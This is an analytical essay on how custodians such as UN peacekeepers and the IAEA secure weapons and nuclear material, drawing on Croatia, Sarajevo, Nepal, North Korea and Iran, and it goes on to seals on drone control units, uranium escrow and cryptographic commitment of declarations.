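The UN tried again in Croatia after a new ceasefire in March 1994. Both sides were to move tanks and artillery at least 20 kilometers from the front. Where their territory was too narrow for that, the weapons went into storage sites, 136 on the Serb side and 49 on the Croatian side.

These sites did not stop anyone who wanted the weapons from taking them. The owners kept the weapons ready for use and regularly took them out for training. UN soldiers lived at some sites but only visited most of them, with a list of what should be there. If a local commander refused a visit, the UN could assume that some of the weapons were gone, and its observers often spotted them elsewhere.

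In March, probably of 1995, Serb forces took 20 tanks, five cannons and three armored vehicles out of UN storage in Sector East. According to the Croatian news agency Hina, a UN spokesman said the Serbs needed them for a three-day exercise and would return them in a few days. When weapons are repeatedly withdrawn for exercises, inspectors will find it hard to tell an exercise from a mobilization. After NATO bombed a Serb airfield in November 1994, most of the heavy weapons in Sector East went back into battle positions.

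### The collection points around Sarajevo

Bosnian Serb forces were besieging Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, and shelling it with heavy weapons. On February 5, 1994, a shell hit its marketplace. Four days later, UN officials brokered an oral ceasefire between the Serbs and the Bosnian government's army that included placing heavy weapons under UN control. A few hours later, NATO issued an ultimatum that gave both sides ten days. The Serbs had to withdraw their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometers from the city center or place them under UN control, and the government had to place its own under UN control. After the deadline, NATO aircraft could attack any heavy weapons still within 20 kilometers of the center and outside UN control.

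The Serbs removed most of their weapons from the zone. The UN put the rest in eight collection points under armed guard. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues report 286 heavy weapons for the Serbs (260 in an early count) and about 80 for the government side.

The UN would have preferred fewer sites, but it was short of time and troops, and the Serbs accepted UN control more readily if their weapons stayed spread out. This also let the Serbs take the weapons back whenever they liked. General Cot later said that another 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers would have made the operation more efficient. In some places, such as Tilava Hill, the weapons never reached a collection point, and UN soldiers could only watch them.

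At 3:50 a.m. on August 5, 1994, Serb forces seized a T-55 tank and three armored vehicles from a collection point that Ukrainian peacekeepers were guarding in the suburb of Ilidza. At 7:15 the UN's chief of staff demanded that the Serb commanders return the weapons. Hina (1994) reported that afternoon that the UN was threatening to use all available means, possibly including air strikes. French peacekeepers had seen a Serb tank and an armored vehicle on the move north of the city, but Serb soldiers kept them too far away to tell whether these were the stolen ones.

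The UN had few options between a telephone call and an air strike. A strike needed both UN and NATO consent, and NATO did take limited action around Sarajevo on some occasions. But bombing could lead Serb forces to retaliate against the aid convoys, which were the mission's main purpose in Bosnia, or to take the small groups of peacekeepers at the scattered sites as human shields. A commander might well accept those risks to stop a bombardment of the city but hesitate to take them over four stolen vehicles.

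Even so, the exclusion zone sharply reduced shelling of the city and let its inhabitants live fairly normally for a little over a year, although the Serb blockade continued. In April 1995, shortly before the trouble grew worse, a UN official in Zagreb said he was amazed there was not more of it, since the war was still going on in the rest of the country.

### Nepal's containers

Nepal's civil war between the state and the Communist Party of Nepal (Maoist) began in 1996 and killed well over 10,000 people. The two sides made peace in November 2006. The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), which Krishna Bahadur Mahara negotiated for the Maoists and Krishna Prasad Sitoula for the government, set out what would happen to their soldiers and weapons. Maoist fighters would gather in seven main camps, each with three smaller ones nearby, and store their weapons in the main camps.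 The Nepal Army would stay in its barracks, except for duties such as guarding borders, banks and airports.

Each main camp stored its weapons on shelves in white shipping containers inside a fenced area. An inventory listed each weapon's type, caliber and serial number. The UN supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander held the key. He could open the containers at any time, and the rest of the system was meant to ensure that someone would notice if he did.

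A camera filmed the storage area day and night, and UN monitors watched the pictures from an office inside the camp. Floodlights came on automatically after dark. A device on each door registered when somebody opened it. If the door was opened before anyone had switched off a "safe button", which was meant for regular inspections, sirens sounded in both the UN office and the commander's office. The monitors also made random, unannounced inspections, always with a Maoist representative present.

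The siren in the commander's office also protected him, even though he had the key. If one of his own men broke in, he would know as soon as the UN did, and he could act before the other side assumed the break-in had been ordered from above.

The Maoists stored 2,855 weapons. They kept 524 to guard the camps, one fewer than the agreement allowed, and 96 to protect their leaders until the two sides agreed on what to do with those weapons. These figures come from UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*. The Nepal Army then had to store an equal number. Fourteen UN teams barcoded the weapons at a barracks in Kathmandu and loaded them into 14 containers.

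Registration of the army's own 2,855 weapons finished on April 12, 2007, according to The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* (2007). An army commander kept the key, and UN monitors and cameras watched the containers around the clock, as they did in the Maoist camps. The army lacked some of the types of weapons the Maoists had handed in, so it stored some better ones instead, such as factory-made mortars.

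The equality was partly symbolic, because the Maoists were supposed to store all their weapons, with exceptions for guards and leaders, while the army stored only a matching number and kept the rest in its barracks. Matching the numbers let the Maoists present storage as a mutual step, whereas a one-sided handover would have looked like surrender.

The UN mission ended in January 2011. On its last day, the government and the Maoists agreed on a successor to monitor the weapons, which allowed UN headquarters to consider lending Nepal the cameras. UN News' *Nepal* quotes the departing head of the mission on this and mentions no improper opening of a container. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because a farewell statement is unlikely to list violations. The door devices and the monitors' logs would be better sources.

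The Maoists kept the keys for some months more. On August 31 they agreed to give them to the monitors of a committee of Nepal's political parties, according to ShareSansar's *Maoists agree to hand over keys to arms containers*, a reprinted newspaper report. They agreed at the committee's first meeting under a new prime minister, Baburam Bhattarai, also a Maoist. The leader of a rival party, the Nepali Congress, asked for the weapons as well. The Maoist chairman declined, saying this was difficult to decide immediately but his party would do it in a month and a half. A Congress member of the committee called the decision late but positive and wanted to see how the Maoists would carry it out.

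### Four explanations

The Nepalese system may have lasted longer because of its design, because both sides locked up the same number of weapons, because nobody attacked, or because the parties were getting closer to a political settlement. The Yugoslav cases help test these explanations because the UN's stores there varied from place to place.

| Stores | Who controlled access | What the other side did with its weapons | Attack or air strike | What the owners did |
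|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors East, North and South, 1992–93 | The UN and a local authority, with one lock each | Pulled heavy weapons back but kept them | Croatian attack near Sector South | Took heavy weapons back |
| Sector West, 1992–95 | The UN, perhaps with a local authority | Pulled heavy weapons back | None until May 1995 | Left them in the stores in January 1993 |
| Croatian ceasefire sites, 1994–95 | Mostly the owners, with UN visits | Stored some too | NATO strike on a Serb airfield | Took them out for training and redeployment |
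| Sarajevo, 1994 | Armed UN guards | Handed in about 80 | War continued elsewhere in Bosnia | Seized four vehicles at Ilidza |
| Nepal, 2007–11 | The owners, with a UN alarm | Stored an equal number | None | Still had them in containers at the end of August 2011 |

The lock alone explains little about whether weapons stayed in storage. Armed guards at Ilidza did not keep the Serbs out, while the Maoists left most of their weapons in containers to which they had the keys. However, the Croatian ceasefire sites show that a lock provides almost no control when the weapons' owner has a key and there is no good alarm.

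Both sides stored weapons around Sarajevo and at the ceasefire sites, so equal treatment was not enough either, though it may still be necessary. In April 1993, with Serb forces a kilometer from the center of Srebrenica, the Bosnian government's commander agreed that only his side would hand over its weapons there. The UN collected fewer than half of the weapons in the area. Those who kept a rifle judged the risk correctly, since Serb forces took the town in July 1995 and murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys.

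Fear of attack is the explanation that best fits the events in Croatia. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues conclude that an outside force can disarm a party only if it fully and credibly takes over that party's security. The contrast between Sector West and the other three sectors supports this conclusion, because the same war put the Serbs in all four under pressure in the same month. But the threat was also more distant in Sector West, so the difference may be due to geography rather than the UN's promise of security. Nepal provides no evidence on this point, because nobody attacked either side's camps.

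In Nepal, a settlement under way also gave the Maoists something to lose. The country was preparing to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. The agreement offered possible places in the state's security forces, but only to fighters registered in the camps, which gave them a personal reason to stay there. The Serbs in Croatia could expect nothing comparable from waiting. General Satish Nambiar, the UN force's first commander there, believed the parties could have negotiated a settlement during disarmament, but international attention had shifted to Bosnia. Progress need not be steady, however. The Maoists agreed to give up their keys in August 2011, when Nepal's peace process had been stuck since June.

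Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues also argue that every successful operation they studied combined an agreement in both parties' interest with a credible threat or use of force. This rule is hard to test, because a threat is easy to call credible once the other side has given in. Nepal seems to be an exception, because the agreement there provided for civilian UN monitors, who could not have forced either army to do anything.

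Comparing Croatia and Nepal alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the two cases differed on all four counts. They also differed in scale, since the UN watched tanks and artillery at about 200 depots in Croatia and mostly lighter weapons at eight places in Nepal. And the parties chose the design themselves. Two sides that trusted each other enough to leave the keys with the owners might have respected a double lock just as well, and the Krajina Serbs might have opened white containers like Nepal's in January 1993 as quickly as they broke into the depots.

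### A shared lock or an alarm

A double lock is supposed to let the custodian prevent the removal of weapons, while an alarm only lets it confirm that a removal has happened. On the owner's territory, the double lock adds only the delay of breaking a padlock. The UN's lock in the Croatian depots worked in practice much like a seal, since its main effect was to make a removal obvious.

The two designs still differ for an honest owner that comes under attack and wants its weapons back. With a double lock, it has to get the UN's consent or break in, possibly past UN soldiers. With an alarm, it can open the door at once and explain afterward. The double lock is therefore harder to accept for a party that expects an attack, and a custodian that cannot stop the attack has no good answer when that party asks for its weapons. However, the alarm also lets an aggressor rearm within minutes.

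An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond to it. In Nepal, the UN could report an opened container to a joint committee of both armies, which it chaired. The Nepal Army could also have rearmed immediately from its own containers or the much larger stock in its barracks. A Maoist commander who emptied his containers would therefore have gained only a few minutes' lead on an opponent with more weapons. If the Maoists had been stronger, the siren would have warned the army of an attack it might not have been able to stop.

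Both designs also leave out undeclared weapons. At the Croatian ceasefire sites, the owners sometimes brought in weapons that had not been on the UN's lists, which means they had been keeping them elsewhere. The Nepalese inventory recorded the serial number of every rifle in a container, but the agreement relied on the parties' own reports and whatever the monitors could check for any rifles still outside.

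## What can an IAEA seal guarantee?

In Nepal, UN monitors worked inside the camps where the containers stood. The IAEA has a similar task at nuclear sites, but it cannot afford to keep someone at each one day and night. Most countries have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency so it can check that none goes into bombs. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras to preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that nobody has moved or changed the material since the last check.

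This record saves a lot of measuring. Suppose an inspector measures the plutonium in a container and seals it. If the seal is still intact two years later, the agency can still rely on the old measurement. If the seal is broken, the agency has to measure again, even if nobody took anything.

### A copper cap and a cut cable

The IAEA's standard metal seal dates from the 1960s and is no larger than a coin. According to the agency, staff number each seal and record the unique markings on its inner surfaces before an inspector receives it. At the plant, the inspector runs a multistranded wire around the item, threads the wire through the seal's metal base and snaps a double copper cap onto the base, hiding the markings inside.

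Months or years later, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the seal's markings with the record. If they match, the seal is the one the agency issued. A forger would have to reproduce marks that he could not see without opening the seal. In 2021, the IAEA verified over 17,000 of these passive seals, which need no power.

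The method's weakness is that it is slow. If somebody cut a seal the day after an inspection and fitted a good forgery, the agency might not find out until the next seal reached Vienna. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) gives timeliness as one reason to develop a seal that inspectors can verify in the field. The IAEA has since shown such a seal and a handheld device for checking it.

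Inspectors can also check an older fiber-optic seal, the COBRA, on the spot. The inspector loops a cable containing many light-carrying cores around the item and closes the seal's body over both ends, which cuts some of the cores at random. Light sent through the cable then passes only through the uncut cores and comes out in an unpredictable pattern. The inspector records the pattern and checks at the next visit that it hasn't changed. Anyone who cuts the cable and fits a new seal will get a different pattern.

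An electronic seal can shorten the wait further. The IAEA's 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, lists VACOSS, a reusable fiber-optic loop seal that the agency can check remotely. A signal from an electronic seal can also trigger the newest cameras in the handbook.

A thief could defeat all these designs by leaving the seal intact and cutting a hole in the back of the box, so inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers each plausible removal route with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera.

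A good seal prevents a state from opening a container in secret, but it can't physically keep the state out. Anyone with wire cutters can open a seal, and a stronger device would not change much, because the state owns the building and has all the time and tools it needs.

### Cameras on the host's premises

A camera can show who opened a container and, with two pictures, which way the contents went. The IAEA points its cameras to cover the whole area and sets them to take at least two pictures during the fastest possible removal. If moving a cask out of a hall takes at least twenty minutes, for example, a picture every ten minutes is enough. This works best in places where little happens, such as storage ponds for used reactor fuel, because in a busy workshop legitimate movements would fill the record.

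The camera stands in the host's building and usually runs on the host's electricity, so the agency needs to know that its pictures are genuine. Newer cameras use public-key cryptography, which lets the agency check a picture much as a drone would check a signed halt order. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the pictures. The sensitive parts are inside an electronically sealed core, so other people can replace the parts around it without casting doubt on the data.

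A signature cannot show that the scene in front of the lens was real. If somebody holds a photograph of an undisturbed room up to the camera, the camera will sign its picture of the photograph like any other image. In 2011 the agency was developing a laser range finder to counter this, presumably because a photograph would be much closer to the camera than the far wall. Images recorded in the dark prove nothing, so the agency also has battery-powered lamps for when the building's own lights fail.

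Some cameras send their pictures to Vienna in near real time, if the host allows it. Others store them until an inspector arrives. A host that stops cooperating can keep any pictures still in the building, even if cryptography protects them against alteration.

### North Korea in December 2002

The seals at Nyongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, were part of a 1994 agreement with the United States. North Korea froze a small reactor and several related plants, including one for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. In exchange, the United States undertook to arrange two modern power reactors for North Korea. The IAEA monitored the freeze with inspectors who were always at the site and cameras that ran around the clock.

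In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret program for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The seals could not have revealed it, because they covered only declared facilities. The international consortium building the new reactors then suspended the fuel oil deliveries that were also part of the deal.

On December 12 North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which the director general sent to the agency's governing board at the end of the month, describes what followed day by day. The director general proposed an urgent meeting of experts. North Korea answered that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States,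 and invited the inspectors to remove and collect the equipment.

On December 21 North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor, and the inspectors told IAEA headquarters in Vienna the same day. The next day the staff cut all the seals at the pond that held over 8,000 used fuel rods. By December 24 they had also cut seals at the plants that made and reprocessed fuel. They covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, according to the IAEA official who was in contact with the inspectors. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras.

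No custodian could expect to detect tampering much faster than this, because the agency had nine days' warning and eyewitnesses and knew which material was exposed. The response was far slower than the detection.

| Date | Event | Days after the first cut |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze | 9 days before |
| December 21 | It cuts seals at the reactor, and the IAEA learns of it | 0 |
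| December 31 | Scheduled departure of the last inspectors | 10 |
| February 12, 2003 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the UN Security Council | 53 |
| April 9 | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 109 |
| End of June | The date by which North Korea says it finished reprocessing the rods | About 190 |
| October 9, 2006 | North Korea reports its first nuclear test | 1,388 |

The dates from 2003 onward come from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* and its later review, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). The review adds that each reprocessing campaign North Korea announced in that decade lasted four to five months, so if the 2003 announcement was true, the work was well under way when the Security Council discussed the matter.

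With the inspectors gone, even simple questions became hard to answer. In late January, the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) discussed reports that American satellites had seen trucks moving fuel rods at the site. The rods might have been used fuel going to reprocessing, new fuel for the reactor, or both, and an inspector at the pond could have found out which in an afternoon. A month later, the IAEA saw signs of activity at the reactor in satellite images but could not confirm that it had restarted, according to UN News' *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea* (2003).

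The seals still had some value. According to the IAEA's review, the plant reprocessed no fuel during the eight years of the freeze. North Korea held back because of the agreement, not because the seals could physically stop it, but the seals gave the United States a reason to believe that North Korea was complying. When the agreement collapsed, they left no doubt about who had opened the pond and when.

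### Iran since June 2025

A broken seal can bring a quicker response, as Iran's own history shows. Iranian workers removed seals at one nuclear installation in August 2005 and at the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in early February, as *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts. The referral was fast because the dispute was already well advanced, and it only passed the matter to another body.

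The present gap in monitoring began instead with the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily. On June 13, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. As of November 2026, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

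The agency's last figures include 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent that a bomb usually requires, and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency cannot verify where either stock is.

In September 2025, Iran reached an agreement in Cairo with Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and then for a time let inspectors into several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement after the UN reimposed sanctions later that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites throughout.

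Iran's new war with the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities "have also been hit" in this war. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* counts no major strikes on nuclear sites after June 2025, so the later hits were presumably smaller. The heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In September, about fifteen months after the agency lost track of the uranium, its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

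The situation had not improved by November 19, 2026. At a board meeting that day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to readmit the inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr. The four governments said no technical obstacle prevented the agency from reaching the bombed sites.

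Iran's objection is mainly about security. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would stay out until the war had ended for good and Iran's other conditions had been met. *غروسي*, an Arabic report in Asharq Al-Awsat, says he suspected that the request to visit damaged sites was meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. The concern is not absurd, since an accurate account of which tunnels survived would help someone plan another strike, though it is also a convenient argument for a government with something to hide. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi has promised efforts to protect confidential information, but he cannot guarantee that the sites will not be bombed again.

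The Serbs in Croatia had the same complaint about the UN force that held their tanks. In both cases the custodian asked a party under attack to give up some protection but could not stop the attacker. Grossi wants to start with gradual technical steps and leave the larger dispute to the diplomats. Iran now says the inspectors cannot return without a broader political agreement.

### Why returning is not enough

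If Iran let the inspectors in tomorrow, they could weigh the uranium they found, but they could not simply resume the old record. An intact seal is evidence only for the period since it was attached, so a new one would not account for the past eighteen months.

If inspectors dug out nine-tenths of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, the missing tenth, about 44 kilograms, might be under rubble, or an explosion might have scattered it, or somebody might have driven it away in June 2025. Grossi has said that the whole stock could make up to ten bombs, so the missing tenth would be enough for about one. Even finding the whole stock would not rule out uranium that Iran had enriched during the gap at a place the agency had never seen. If Iran sent the material abroad, the recipient could weigh it but would also be unsure whether it was everything.

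Inspectors who return after an absence may be able to establish only part of what happened while they were away, as in North Korea. They came back in July 2007 and put on new seals. The operator told them that enough fuel for two full loads had gone into the reactor since 2003, which agreed with the agency's own estimate of the fuel that remained. In another building, they found a uranium dioxide production line still running and could not estimate how much it had made since they left. The agency could therefore check the operator's account where an earlier inventory existed, but not where production had continued. The inspectors had to leave again in April 2009 and have not been back.

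Some lost evidence cannot be recovered. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from establishing whether it was the original load. This mattered because earlier samples had suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors later kept the rods under seal for years, but they could no longer reconstruct the history of the reactor core. In 2000 the agency estimated that verifying North Korea's 1992 initial declaration would take three to four years with full cooperation.

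The IAEA's wording on Iran reflects this limit. The agency has said that it cannot rule out that someone diverted material to a weapon, but it has not concluded that anyone did. It is reporting only a missing record, though a rival that already expects cheating may treat that as an accusation.

### A seal on a weapon's control unit

Two rivals with autonomous weapons could use seals for a narrower purpose. Suppose A and B, the two states in the strait, agree to put a halt receiver in every drone. A custodian inspects the box holding the receiver and control computer, checks the software and seals the box. If the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody has opened the box to remove the receiver or replace the computer.

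The owner could still disable the halt without touching the seal, by disconnecting an antenna outside the box or installing new software through a data port or by radio. The custodian would have to seal the ports and the antenna connection too, and find a way to check the software. Even then, the seals would cover only declared drones, as the seals at Nyongbyon did not cover the enrichment program.

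Maintenance would also cause problems, because nuclear seals suit containers that stay shut for years, while armed forces constantly repair and update their equipment. Sweden's planned underground store for used fuel poses a similar problem, because operators will ship containers there about once a day for decades. Sending an inspector to attach and remove every seal would overburden the IAEA, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), which considers seals that the state's own operators could handle. Two hostile armed forces would find it harder to trust each other's technicians with the seals.

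A custodian could inspect a random sample instead. Suppose A has 500 sealed drones and the custodian may choose any 20 for a thorough check. If A has tampered with 50 drones, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If A has tampered with only five, the chance falls to about 19 percent. Sampling would therefore likely expose a plan to keep a large part of the fleet fighting after a halt, but it could easily miss a handful of altered drones, which would do less damage.

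All of this has to happen before the shooting starts. In the hypothetical clash in the strait, the swarms could destroy each other in ninety seconds. If the custodian inspected a metal seal once a year, the interval between checks would be about 350,000 times as long as the battle. Eyewitnesses saw North Korea's seals being removed, but even if their report had reached Vienna within an hour, the battle could have been fought forty times by then. The Security Council took roughly 100,000 times as long as the battle to express concern.

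An electronic seal with a live radio link could report an opening within seconds. The custodian would still have to find out whether the cause was sabotage, a repair or a hard landing, and could not easily tell a jammed link from a broken one. A halt order would not help if the halt receiver was the missing part. The custodian could warn the other state, but a government that learns in a crisis that its rival has just opened 200 control units may decide to fire first.

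## Can weapons material or military secrets be left in escrow?

A seal leaves nuclear material with its owner, who can cut the seal and use the material, as North Korea did in 2002. If an outsider moves the material to another country, the owner can no longer get at it quickly. A state can also put secrets in escrow, for example by depositing a list of its weapons sites for a rival to read later. This carries a different risk because disclosure to the rival cannot be undone, whereas a state whose uranium is returned has lost only time.

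### Iran's uranium

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and Russia, to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. That December, Iranian state television and the American side both announced that Iran had shipped a batch of low-enriched uranium to Russia by sea, according to a report from the Chinese state agency Xinhua carried by China Review News (2026). The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then built up a new, more dangerous stock, including the uranium enriched to 60 percent that IAEA inspectors can no longer account for.

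Iran seemed willing to repeat the shipment, at least in part. Before the war that began in February 2026, it signaled that it might send half of its uranium enriched to 60 percent abroad, according to a Reuters story in CNA's *Supreme Leader says enriched uranium must stay in Iran, Iranian sources say*. President Putin said on May 9 that the United States, Israel and Iran had all later agreed to send the uranium to Russia, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). By his account, Washington then insisted that it go only to the United States, and Iran refused to send it anywhere.

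Putin was promoting his own country as custodian, so his account should be read with some caution. China Review News also cites American press reports that President Trump turned down the Russian offer in a phone call, which makes it uncertain how far Washington ever agreed. But sending the highly enriched uranium to the United States was under discussion. Vedomosti (2026), a Moscow newspaper, reported that month that a possible deal might include it.

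If Putin is right, the talks failed over the choice of custodian. Neither Russia nor the United States would be a neutral one. Russia would reassure Iran because, as Putin put it, Iran would be sending the uranium to a friendly state, but that friendship also gives Washington reason to worry that Russia might hand it back. The United States is at war with Iran, so Iran would regard sending the uranium there as surrender.

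In May, Iran's Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered that the near-weapons-grade uranium stay in the country, two senior Iranian sources told Reuters. Iranian officials have since said publicly that it will not leave. On October 20 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called it "a national treasure" for use only inside Iran, according to Sputnik's *Head of Iran's Security Council Says Enriched Nuclear Materials Will Not Leave* (2026). In November he said Iran needed it to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, as reported in The Korea Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). He had met Putin in the Kremlin the week before, and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that Iran had told Moscow of its decision.

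Some navies run reactors on highly enriched uranium, but the submarine argument is also convenient, because it lets Iran describe a stock that other governments call excessive as one it needs. The two sources told Reuters that top officials also had a less public reason, believing that sending the uranium away would leave Iran more vulnerable to future American and Israeli attacks. The sources did not explain why. The stock might deter an attacker who fears that Iran would respond by building a bomb, or it might be the best thing Iran has to bargain with. Tehran Times' *Iran’s Big ‘NO’ to Transfer of Enriched Nuclear Material* openly mentions the second advantage, the "strategic leverage" that the stockpile gives Iran.

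Iran's position may be less rigid than its officials suggest. In September, unnamed sources said Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party, according to *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026). At the end of October, *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported a preliminary draft that included transfer to an agreed third country as one option. *US-Iran Peace Deal Framework Proposes Uranium Transfer, Strait Of Hormuz Reopening* (Free Press Journal) named China as a possible guarantor. These were leaks, and Rezaei contradicted them within two weeks. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi ruled out any transfer abroad, but he also told an Iranian newspaper, "I believe a formula can be found," according to *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’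 on uranium stockpile* (JNS).

### What the owner gives up

A state that sends its uranium abroad loses the use of it, some bargaining power, and control over when it can get the uranium back. The timing matters because the other side usually delivers its concessions in stages. Suppose Iran shipped all its uranium in January in return for a year of gradual sanctions relief, and the relief stopped in March. Iran would have to persuade the custodian to return the uranium against Washington's wishes, and the custodian would then have to deliver it while the American navy was blockading Iran's ports. Russia could ship it across the Caspian Sea, but most other countries would have a harder time.

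This is close to what Iran believes happened after 2015. Araghchi also points to the ceasefire of June 2026, after which, he says, fighting resumed within 15 days. According to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, he doubted the use of a deal that might be broken within two months and followed by another war. Iran's frozen assets have also given it experience of owning something it cannot reach, and their release is among its demands for ending the war.

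Return conditions could ease this fear. The custodian might hold the uranium in ten lots and send one back for every installment of sanctions relief that failed to arrive. But that would not satisfy the United States. According to a single unnamed source in the same Hindustan Times report, it wants a clear roadmap and written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Escrow suits two parties who disagree about when the owner should have its property, whereas Washington's position is that Iran should never have this uranium again.

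### Diluting it at home

Iran could instead keep its highly enriched uranium but move it further from weapons grade by mixing it with uranium that contains less of the fissile isotope, uranium-235. According to Putin, Iran proposed doing this through a joint venture with Russia on Iranian soil. He did not object but doubted that the United States and Israel would accept. On October 1 he said that Russia's own offer to take some of the uranium still stood, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported.

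For a few days in June, the United States and Iran seemed to have settled on dilution. Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Trump accepted dilution inside Iran, under UN inspectors, as one possible solution. American officials then said that Iran had agreed to dilute its uranium under a peace deal, according to Gulf News' *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*. The two sides had not yet discussed the mechanism, and the deal soon broke down in a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. By July, the United States was again saying there would be no agreement unless Iran handed over the uranium, as i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026) reported. The talks were still deadlocked on December 1, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran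 talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

The United States might hesitate because dilution can be reversed. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. If Iran mixed its 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium with about 5,650 kilograms of natural uranium, it would have about 6,100 kilograms at 5 percent, a level suited to power reactors. But most enrichment work goes into the early stages. By the standard formula, bringing the mixture back to 60 percent would take only about a quarter of the work needed to reach 60 percent from natural uranium. Dilution would therefore delay Iran's return to 60 percent, and the length of the delay would depend on how many centrifuges Iran has left.

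Someone would also have to dig out the uranium. The US government says more than 900 pounds (about 410 kilograms) of it lies under the rubble of the bombed sites.

### A declaration that nobody else can read

A state can hide a list of its nuclear sites more easily than several hundred kilograms of uranium, but it has to be more careful about showing the list. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) reports, and rejects, a claim Iran's mission in Vienna made on November 18 that others could use inspectors' information to target Iranian facilities. North Korea has the same problem on a larger scale, because the United States has asked it for a full list of its nuclear sites and weapons, which would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

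If a neutral bank or government held the list, interested intelligence services would try to bribe or hack it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way to do without a custodian. The state writes a complete declaration at the outset and keeps it at home. At first it publishes only a short number that commits the state to every entry, and it then reveals the entries one at a time as negotiations advance.

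The number comes from a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short "fingerprint". Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. If the function is good, nobody can work out an unpredictable text from its fingerprint or find two texts with the same fingerprint.

State A, from the strait example, has 500 drones in four depots. Its rival B wants to know where they are, but A fears that B would bomb them. For each depot, A writes an entry, adds a long random number and calculates the fingerprint of the two together. The fingerprints shown here are invented four-digit numbers; real ones are far longer.

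| Depot | Entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbor, 120 drones | 4817 |
| 2 | Airfield, 80 drones | 0932 |
| 3 | Island, 200 drones | 7745 |
| 4 | Tunnel, 100 drones | 2608 |

A then combines the fingerprints in pairs. It feeds 4817 and 0932 into the same function and gets 5521, then feeds in 7745 and 2608 and gets 3094. It combines these two results the same way and gets 8163. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. A gives B the number 8163, from which B can learn nothing about the depots.

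Six months later, after the talks have gone well, A agrees to reveal the island. It gives B the entry for depot 3 with its random number, along with the fingerprints 2608 and 5521. B calculates the island's fingerprint, 7745, combines it with 2608 to get 3094, and combines 5521 with that to get 8163. This matches the number A handed over at the start, so the entry was in the original declaration. Inspectors can now go to the island and count the drones.

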